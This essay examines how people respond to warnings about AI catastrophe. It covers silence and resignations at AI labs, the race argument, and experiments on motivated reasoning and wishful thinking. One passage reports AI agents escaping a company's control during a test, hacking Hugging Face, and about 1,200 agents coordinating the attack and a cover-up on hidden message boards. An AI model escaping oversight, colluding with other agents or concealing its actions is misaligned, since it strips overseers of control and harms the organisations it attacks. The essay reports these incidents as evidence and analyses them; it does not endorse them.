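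Tiede and colleagues found a weaker effect. According to Milligan, participants who learned that 68% of people were willing to give to WWF said they were more willing to do so themselves, but they did not give more. The University of Erfurt, where Tiede works, reports that their willingness did not rise either. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* describes another German study, in which learning of the consensus had little effect on people's own beliefs or intentions.

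The results may differ because the American participants were dividing money they had not earned, which is easier to give away than 1% of a household's income. Learning what other people think seems to shift low-cost decisions a little and costly ones hardly at all. Donations are also an indirect test, because people who learn they are in the majority should first find it easier to speak. A Stanford psychologist who was not involved in Tiede's research told Milligan that public behaviour, such as protesting, might influence peers more than private giving does.

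### The question missing from AI polls

No pollster seems to have asked people how many others they think are worried about an AI catastrophe. The closest result comes from the Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that about half of respondents said the AI leaders who issue warnings genuinely believe them. Those answers show what respondents think of executives, not whether they think their neighbours are afraid. The result is more relevant to dismissal, because people who think the warnings are salesmanship have a reason to discount them.

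By the rough line above, people would guess that only about 46% share the concern that 73% expressed in the Quinnipiac University Poll, even if everyone discussed the subject openly. Pollsters should therefore ask the same questions about something people mention freely, such as the price of petrol, to see whether the gap is larger for AI. They should also ask when respondents last talked about AI and with whom.

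Americans who were worried about AI in September 2026 had little reason to think they were alone. On 18 September, Landymore (2026) published an article with the exaggerated headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. If anything can serve as Yudkowsky's fire alarm, this was close to it, and people who had been silent only because they felt outnumbered should have started talking.

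SmarterArticles concludes that nothing happened. Its clearest evidence is a march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London. But the march took place in February, more than six months before the warnings, and its organizers called it the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. It is better evidence of why worried people might have felt alone earlier in the year, since a march of 300 was one of the few signs of others' worry that a Londoner could see.

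Some of the silence about AI risk is inattention, even among specialists. According to *my hobby running deranged surveys*, only 63% of the 38 people questioned at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in 2024 knew that "AGI" stood for artificial general intelligence. Researchers who don't recognize the term are unlikely to be deliberately keeping quiet about it, though some may know the idea by another name. People can evidently give a firm answer on a subject they seldom think about. In the same writer's online polls of the American public, 75% thought that building superintelligent AI was a bad idea and 6% thought it was a good one.

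It is harder to tell whether politicians have been hiding concern about AI risk. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. They may have been privately worried but reluctant to speak out alone, or they may never have thought about the issue until somebody asked.

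### Not wanting to think about it

AI companies are a different case, because their staff discuss extinction in public. Speaking openly used to be harder. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI quotes, said it had been "almost dangerous" for one's career to admit to being worried. A spiral of silence depends on this kind of social pressure, but people who keep quiet because they see a risk to their careers are not deceiving themselves.

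Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, gave a more private reason for avoiding the subject. Asked why it had taken him so long to take the danger seriously, he said that it is hard for someone's ego to accept that decades of their own work might be very dangerous to humanity. "I didn't want to think too much about it," he said, adding that this was probably true of others. His admission is better evidence of avoidance than an accusation would be, because he has some access to his own motives and little reason to invent this one.

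Even so, Bengio gave this account after changing his mind, when he had his earlier indifference to explain. For much of his career AI systems could do very little, so researchers were right not to spend time worrying that AI would take over the world. He also spoke for himself and could only guess about his colleagues. Field and others have since asked AI researchers for their own views on the danger, but not what they think their colleagues believe.

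### The resignation and the reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they face, but did not call it fake. According to Coxon, researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

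The next day Evan Hubinger, head of alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A senior employee taking part in a conspiracy of silence would not write this publicly. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone.

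Wennerberg thinks that such talk has lost its force. He writes that if he believed humanity had a 10 to 50% chance of dying out next year, he would be out of his mind with fear, whereas safety researchers discuss the risk in precise, clinical terms. He finds it easier to believe the Stop AI protesters, some of whom have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates. He also suspects that the researchers enjoy the drama without acknowledging it.

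But it is hard to judge what people believe from their tone. Surgeons speak calmly of operations that may kill the patient. Hubinger also spends his working life on the problem, so he has accepted at least some of what his estimate implies he should do. The dispute is over whether he should also do something else, such as leave or call for the company to stop. If he should and he avoids the thought, that would be implicatory denial, but readers can't tell from his posts whether he avoids it.

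Coxon gave the BBC a different picture of his former colleagues. According to SmarterArticles, he said that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened", and that some were quietly making contingency plans and had looked at property in the country. If so, it is more acceptable in these companies to discuss the odds of extinction than to admit personal fear, much as the Norwegians Norgaard studied valued staying cool. People who look for a house in the country have understood the warning, but their response protects only themselves.

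When Hubinger says "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he is also making a claim about what his colleagues think. He may be right, but at a company where talk of catastrophe is common, pluralistic ignorance could hide doubt instead of worry. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated might keep quiet, and everyone would then overestimate how worried the staff are.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) covers his resignation and includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's job was to write about the dangers, so this is not a case of silence either. His complaint fits the idea that people still discuss the risk but with little effect, and fits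 it better than the other cases do. But one word from a departing employee is slight evidence, and an outsider with access could check OpenAI's reply by counting how often a safety finding has delayed a launch.

### Building what one warns about

The companies justify continuing by arguing that if the most worried developers stop, the least worried will lead. Anthropic has publicly made a version of this race argument for years. People openly defend it as a strategy, unlike the excuses that the residents Norgaard studied gave when climate change came up.

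Its best defense is that a company at the frontier can do things outsiders cannot. Its researchers can study the most capable models, which may behave in ways that weaker ones do not. Its rivals also listen to it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he argued that companies should deliberately control how fast AI gains new abilities. SmarterArticles reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. A chief executive who had shut his company down in protest would be very unlikely to have got that response. Hubinger's warning also drew worldwide attention largely because of where he works.

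Critics answer that a careful company also speeds up the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, its research and example cut that risk by a fifth, and its competition raises the risk by a quarter by making everyone rush. The two effects cancel, since 20% × 1.25 × 0.8 is 20%. If competition adds less than a quarter, the company should stay in the race, and if it adds more, the company should get out. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people best placed to estimate them work for companies that would have to close if they turned out to increase the risk overall.

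Coxon thinks private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems, even if their reasoning is sound. The companies can reply that they have asked for rules, but asking for rules while building as fast as existing rules allow leaves the decision with them until somebody legislates.

Wennerberg points to a different future, favoured by the conservative writer Gregory Conti, in which people treat AI like human cloning, as something they could do but don't. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the AI race unstoppable in principle. But human cloning was much easier to give up because it offered no trillion-dollar market or military advantage.

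In October Bengio urged staff who care about safety to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice carries some weight because he has described how hard it is to think clearly about the danger of one's own work. But if four people on a team of ten are worried, and three of them leave and the company replaces them with people who are not, the fourth has no one on the team who shares the concern. Resignations like Coxon's can therefore get people talking about the risk outside a company while making the worried staff who remain less likely to speak up.

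### What would have to be known

An outside body could survey staff at several companies at once and publish only the totals, so that managers couldn't identify anyone on a small team. It would ask staff to estimate the risk and to guess what the typical colleague would estimate. It should then ask whether the company ought to stop building stronger models, how many colleagues would say so, and whether the respondent has ever said so in a meeting. The questions about stopping matter most, because staff might discuss the odds of extinction freely while nobody dares to suggest stopping. The survey should include former staff, since the most worried people may have left.

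To find out whether talk has any effect, a researcher would have to do what Norgaard did and sit in on ordinary meetings for months, noting each time anybody raised the danger and what happened next. A questionnaire would not show this. If the staff are keeping a shared silence, they should discuss the danger in the canteen but not in meetings. If talk no longer affects decisions, they should raise the danger in meetings without any change to the launch date. The researcher would also need to see the test results, because a team that launches on time after reassuring tests has not ignored anything.

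A company that is following a strategy should have staff who can say what would make it stop, and their answers should roughly agree. An observer could write those conditions down and check a year later which had been met and how the company had responded.

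## Telling motivated avoidance from reasoned dismissal

Most people who hear a warning about AI and carry on as before have not written down what would make them change course, and their reason for carrying on could be fear, a wish to keep their shares, or good judgment.

Suppose a librarian and an accountant both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then read that the heads of several AI companies have warned of one. The librarian gives such a warning a 45% chance if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 9. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 9 to 9, so her estimate rises to 50%. The accountant thinks companies would warn anyway, because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful. He puts the chance of a warning at 88% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.1. His odds become 1.1 to 9, so his estimate rises to only 11%.

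Neither has made a mistake. If another warning follows and both treat it as fresh evidence of the same kind, the librarian will reach 90% and the accountant 12%. They will differ by 78 points, although they started in agreement and read the same news. A campaigner who met them then might say that the accountant can't face the truth, and a sceptic might call the librarian hysterical.

In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that motivated reasoning is hard to identify in research on climate change beliefs, since people who want to be accurate may still disagree about which evidence is credible.

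The accountant's low opinion of AI companies may itself come from wishful thinking. But if wishful thinking shaped his initial views, he can still respond correctly to all later news, and his responses won't show it.

### Studies with the conclusions swapped

Experiments can run into the same problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two most common designs. In "outcome switching", everyone reads the same description of a study's methods, but some learn that it reached a conclusion their party likes and others one their party dislikes. In "party cues", everyone reads the same information, but the party endorsing it varies. If people think better of whatever suits their side, researchers usually conclude that political motives biased their reasoning.

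Tappin and colleagues object that swapping the conclusion or the endorsement changes more than the motive. Suppose the accountant reads about a test of whether AI models seek power, which he thinks is 10% likely. He believes there is a 70% chance that the laboratory ran the test properly. A proper test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a botched one is right half the time. A proper test would therefore indicate power-seeking 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50% for a botched one. So if the test indicates power-seeking, his confidence that it was run properly should fall from 70% to 46%, and if it doesn't, his confidence should rise to 79%.

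A researcher would see a man rate the same method 33 points higher when he likes the result, even though his wishes played no part in the calculation. Someone who started out 90% confident would show the reverse pattern for equally good reasons. Endorsements also carry information, since a voter whose own party backs a bill can infer that it probably contains nothing she hates.

One solution is to remove the differences in what people already believe. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes how Hubeny and colleagues tried to do this, so that any remaining partisan bias could not come from the two sides having read different news. Another solution is to measure beliefs about facts separately from attitudes. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* did this for Obamacare, the American health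 care law, because people might accept a new fact about the law and still dislike it as much as before. If evidence changes minds less in hostile contexts, as the title says, calling people deniers while giving them a report is probably a poor way to find out how they reason.

### Changing only the stakes

The cleanest test of motive varies only how much a person wants a belief to be true. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* describes an experiment on feedback that varied only how much the belief itself mattered to people. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study fear in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which reports five experiments with 1,714 people.

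In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore an electrode on the wrist and watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 0.15 seconds. They had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each round they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern really tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of a painful shock within eight seconds, whatever they answered. A wrong answer could lose them a bonus, so the only thing they could gain from misjudging a dangerous pattern was a few calmer seconds. Because the dangerous direction changed between rounds, the same pattern was sometimes threatening and sometimes harmless.

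Later experiments replaced the shock with a chance of losing money and tried other tasks.

| Threat | Task | People | Loss of accuracy on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Losing money | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Losing money | Judge the general tilt of eight patterns | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Losing money | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | 407 | 8.5 points |

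Across all participants in these four experiments, people were right 78.1% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.8% about threatening ones. In a fifth experiment, 300 people could lose 50 pence from a starting sum whenever a bad pattern appeared, and another 300 could win 50 pence whenever a good one did. Expected earnings were the same in both groups, but only those facing losses showed wishful thinking, of about 14 points. Those who could win money were slightly pessimistic. This may be why earlier experiments, which mostly offered prizes, had found so little wishful thinking.

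Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to trade comfort against accuracy. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ),

where σ is how much the wait troubles a person, *q* is the chance of harm after a threatening pattern, *Z* is how bad the harm is, *M* is the bonus for accuracy, and λ is the difficulty of fooling oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. Suppose σ*qZ* is 1 and λ is 4.95. With a bonus of £0.10, wishful thinking is 20 points, and with a bonus of £8 it should fall to 11. In the second experiment they raised the bonus by exactly this much, and wishful thinking went from 16.6 points to 17.0. A bonus 200 times larger made no clear difference in the third experiment either, although people took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder.

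Clearer evidence did reduce wishful thinking, which was larger for patterns that were harder to make out. In the dot task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking, whereas the 53% who never counted were right 73% of the time. Among those who sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking, apparently because it got them to count. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that people deceive themselves about as far as the evidence allows, without weighing the consequences. Forecasts about AI can't be checked by counting, so having a great deal at stake may do little to reduce wishful thinking about them.

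The effect is also less informative about individuals than it seems. In the second experiment's high-bonus rounds, where wishful thinking was strongest, people misjudged 39.7% of threatening patterns, compared with 28.8% of patterns when no money was at risk. The threat therefore accounts for about 11 of every 40 errors on threatening patterns, so someone who blamed fear for a particular error would have been wrong nearly three times in four. People do differ in this tendency, and a person's wishful thinking in half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. But measuring the tendency took dozens of rounds, and people don't make dozens of comparable decisions about human extinction.

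Engelmann and colleagues make a similar point about people at risk of Huntington's disease who overestimate their chances of avoiding it. Without an outside change in how much these people want good news, researchers can't attribute their optimism to wishful thinking, or the wishful thinking to anxiety.

### Forgetting bad news and paying to miss it

A motive might also act later, by affecting memory. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, had people take an intelligence test, told them how they compared with a few others in their group, and asked how they thought they ranked, either immediately or a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, but the effect of bad feedback faded, and people recalled bad feedback less well. A reward for accurate beliefs reduced the difference.

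A person who simply judged the feedback unreliable would discount it at once, so the delay suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. In *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar also gave people feedback and questioned them again a week later. Men started out more confident than women, especially in mathematics, and much of that gap remained after the feedback, particularly among those who had received bad news. Yet Coffman and colleagues concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well.

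To apply the method to AI, researchers would ask people about an alarming report and a reassuring one of the same length, on the day they read them and again a month later. If people forgot both equally, that would suggest a lack of interest.

Paying to avoid free information is stronger evidence of motivated avoidance than ignoring it, because someone who merely thinks a fact is useless has no reason to give up money to avoid it. The economists Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff let people pay to avoid being tested for either of two types of herpes virus, and people were three times as likely to pay to avoid the test for the type they feared more. In 2017 the psychologist Jeremy Frimer and others offered people with a view on same-sex marriage a chance to win $10 for reading arguments against their side or $7 for reading arguments that supported it. Most people on both sides chose the smaller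 prize. They might have been protecting their beliefs, but they might equally have found the other side's arguments irritating.

In the case of AI, the main complication is the time it takes to read an article. A person who values her time at $30 an hour should accept anything over $15 to read for half an hour, even if she is certain she will learn nothing. If she turns down $50, something other than the time is deterring her. An experimenter could make a campaigner the same offer to read an article by Pinker.

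### Tests for one person

Nobody can randomly assign legislators a reason to fear AI, so an observer judging a single person or a small group has to rely on signs associated with fair reasoning, each of which can mislead.

| Sign of fair reasoning | Why a fair reasoner might lack it | Why a motivated reasoner might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks out the strongest opposing case | Has heard it before, or can do nothing with it | Reads it only to find faults |
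| Names what would change their mind | The question will stay open for years | Names something they are sure won't happen |
| Holds welcome and unwelcome news to one standard | Has good reason to find the unwelcome news less plausible | Criticizes friendly studies on minor points |
| Accepts bets | Is poor or dislikes gambling | Sincerely believes the comforting conclusion |

People may exaggerate when asked what they have read. Bryan Caplan, the economist who developed the idea of rational irrationality, proposed an "ideological Turing test" in which a person has to explain the opposing view in writing well enough to pass for someone who holds it. On AI risk, a sceptic might explain why an AI system with an ordinary goal could resist being switched off, and a campaigner might explain why hospitals and regulators would slow a superintelligence down. Failing shows that a person doesn't understand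 the other side, perhaps because they never needed to. Fluent writers and former believers will pass whatever their motives, so passing doesn't rule out avoidance.

When people name evidence that would change their minds, it helps to ask how far it would move them. To go from 1% to 10%, a sceptic needs evidence 11 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If she can't think of any, she may have chosen 1% because it sounds moderate. If she can, writing it down makes it harder to decide afterwards that it wasn't what she had in mind. Valentine's proposal to reconsider in 2028 is a rare example of the same exercise from the worried side. It also shows the test's weakness, since nothing that happens in 2028 could settle whether a disaster will follow in 2040.

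Fair reasoners can still judge unwelcome news more harshly, as the accountant did with the test for power-seeking. So an observer should ask him to judge the method before he knows the result, as some journals ask reviewers to do with scientific papers. The observer can also check, without an experiment, whether he treats warnings and silence consistently. If a warning from the companies raises his estimate, their silence must lower it. By the figures above, silence would have lowered both his estimate and the librarian's from 10% to about 6%. Someone who said last year that the companies would speak up if AI were dangerous, and says this year that they speak up only to sell it, is reassured by both silence and warnings. A campaigner who treats warnings as confessions and silence as a cover-up makes the same error by taking both as evidence of danger.

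Hearing about an incident and going a year without hearing of one need not change an estimate of the danger by the same amount. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Because companies hide most of what happens, she has a 9% chance of hearing about a serious incident in a given year if AI is dangerous, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Hearing about one would raise her estimate to 50%, but a quiet year would lower it only to 9.3%. She can therefore reasonably react strongly to incidents and hardly at all to their absence, as long as she lowers her estimate slightly after quiet years.

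Bets are the most popular of these tests among economists, but the pattern experiments give reason to doubt them, because participants misjudged threatening patterns even when they had money at stake. Accepting a bet shows that a person sincerely holds a belief, but they may still hold it because it comforts them.

Bets on extinction are also hard to settle, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. In 2017 Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front, with Yudkowsky to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If a dollar is worth the same to Yudkowsky in both years, he should have accepted only if he thought the world was more likely than not to end by then. But people who need cash often borrow on terms that bad without expecting the world to end, and people also make small public bets to draw attention to an issue. Bets on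 nearer events, such as whether an AI system will copy itself out of a laboratory by a given date, are easier to settle, but sceptics and campaigners may agree on how likely those events are.

### Bulverism

All these tests concern how a person came to hold a belief. Accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but later experiments supported it.

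In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named one form of the fallacy "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes that he need never refute an opponent, because he can assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis insisted that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong".

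In Lewis's example, he has done his accounts and concluded that he has plenty of money in the bank, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. To find out, the friend has to check the sums. Lewis's wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may explain the error.

The rule is sound for arguments, but people also have to rely on one another's word. A friend who couldn't see the accounts would be sensible to ask how badly Lewis wanted to be rich. Anyone can examine Pinker's point that machines depend on chips and electricity supplied by people, so its merit doesn't depend on who makes it. But few people can check a company's statement that its unreleased model is safe or dangerous, so it is reasonable to give that statement less weight if the company has a motive for making it. The accountant did the same when he gave the warning a ratio of 1.1. It would have been Bulverism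 to conclude that the danger was unreal because the companies had something to sell.

### Finding a bias in oneself

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that a friend slipped him the pill should stop trusting the belief until he has checked a history book. Although the belief is true, the pill would have given it to him whatever had happened at Waterloo.

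Most motives influence a judgment without fully determining it. Suppose an engineer with shares in an AI company starts out thinking the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be weak or strong, then studies it and concludes that it is weak. She believes she is a fair judge who would reach that verdict 80% of the time if the case were weak and 20% of the time if it were strong, so she can be 80% confident in it. A colleague then persuades her that her shares have probably influenced her, and that she would have called the case weak 95% of the time if it were weak and 60% of the time if it were strong. Her confidence should fall to about 61%. Discovering the bias weakens her conclusion but doesn't reverse it or show that the warnings are true.

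If she had concluded that the case was strong, her shares would have made that conclusion more convincing. She would reach it 40% of the time if the case were strong and 5% of the time if it weren't, so, starting from even odds, she could be 89% confident that it was strong. The same goes for a longtime campaigner who decides that the danger is small.

Her figures are guesses, and people are poor at guessing their own bias. The psychologist Emily Pronin and others found that people think they are less prone to common biases than the average person. The engineer would do better to repeat the work, if possible with someone who owns no shares, than to adjust a number. She also needs more than a motive to discredit a belief, because almost everyone has some reason to want AI to be safe or to want to have been right about its dangers.

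### Charges of denial and charges of hype

On 14 September 2026, the day Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax, two left-leaning American publications published nearly opposite accusations. In The Nation, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In The Intercept, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) described the executives' warnings as highly convenient for them.

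Futrelle bases the case on incidents reported over one summer. In late July, OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed hacks by their own agents. In August, an independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack and planned it, along with an attempted cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Futrelle compares these reports to cockroaches, because seeing one probably means there are many more.

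The accountant can't dismiss this incident as he dismissed the warnings, because companies may enjoy sounding powerful but gain much less from admitting that their software broke into another business. He might answer that the incident shows careless containment and is weak evidence about whether AI could take over. That is reasonable if he still lets it change his estimate. If he thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, he should move from 11% to about 20%. A sceptic who accepted the investigation but didn't move at all should explain why, and refusing to do so would be better evidence of denial than the scepticism itself.

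"Denier" is still a poor word for sceptics as a group. Some, like the founders of Mechanize, have an obvious interest in dismissing the danger, but others, like Pinker, do not. Pinker answered his opponent's arguments at length, which someone avoiding the subject would not do. His failed forecasts show that he misjudged the technology, but people misjudge things for many reasons besides avoidance. Scepticism also did not follow financial interest as a simple theory of wishful thinking predicts, since some of the most alarming estimates came from people who worked at AI companies.

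Critics of AI companies reply that alarm about AI is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead play up future threats so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and the companies seem to be the only people able to control what they have made.

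He also observes that the nuclear industry has always played down its risks, which seems at odds with the idea that companies benefit from advertising danger. But the risk of explosion doesn't make a reactor better at generating electricity, whereas a model that might overpower humanity must be very capable, so an AI company's warning could at least be a boast.

If profit explains the warnings, they should raise the companies' value, people who gain nothing should seldom join in, and the public should care less about present harms. On the first point, Lennard concedes that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, though a few days of trading prove little. On the second, Coxon gave up his job and left the industry, and according to Futrelle two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, were leaving to join METR. Hubinger still had his job, but he said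 that his own company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which would be a strange thing to say if he were trying to promote it. On the third, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distracted readers from present harms.

Politicians may be easier to distract. Kayser-Bril points out that a 2021 European Commission document did not include the collapse of society in its list of AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' language about extinction and praised voluntary rules in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his theory, but a simpler explanation is that France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules that autumn to protect their own AI developers. His best evidence is that Elon Musk and other executives called for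 a pause on new language models in March 2023, and none of them then paused. That is a good reason to discount what those executives say, though companies in a race would also behave this way if their executives believed their own warnings.

Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than made a secret agreement. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe. Her main complaint is that talk of extinction lets companies avoid answering for harms they already cause, which could be true even if every warning were sincere and accurate. The complaint becomes Bulverism only if a reader takes it as a reason to think the danger imaginary.

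Money is the easiest motive to trace, but status probably matters as much, and the views that earn it depend on where a person works. Clune said that expressing alarm once threatened AI researchers' careers. In an organization devoted to preventing catastrophe, expressing doubt could be riskier. Before attributing a view to status, an observer would need to know what the person's colleagues think. A view that loses someone friends deserves more attention than one that wins approval.

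An experiment could test the charges of denial and hype with the method Engelmann and colleagues used. Researchers would randomly give each participant $50 in shares of AI companies, $50 in an unrelated fund, or $50 that they could keep only if an AI safety campaign reached its fundraising target. Everyone would then read the same ambiguous report about an AI system and estimate the danger. Because of the random assignment, and because participants would have had no time to research their stakes, differences between the groups would have to come from the stakes themselves. If AI shareholders saw less danger than holders of the unrelated fund, that would support the charge of denial. If the campaign group saw more danger than those holders, that would support the charge of hype.
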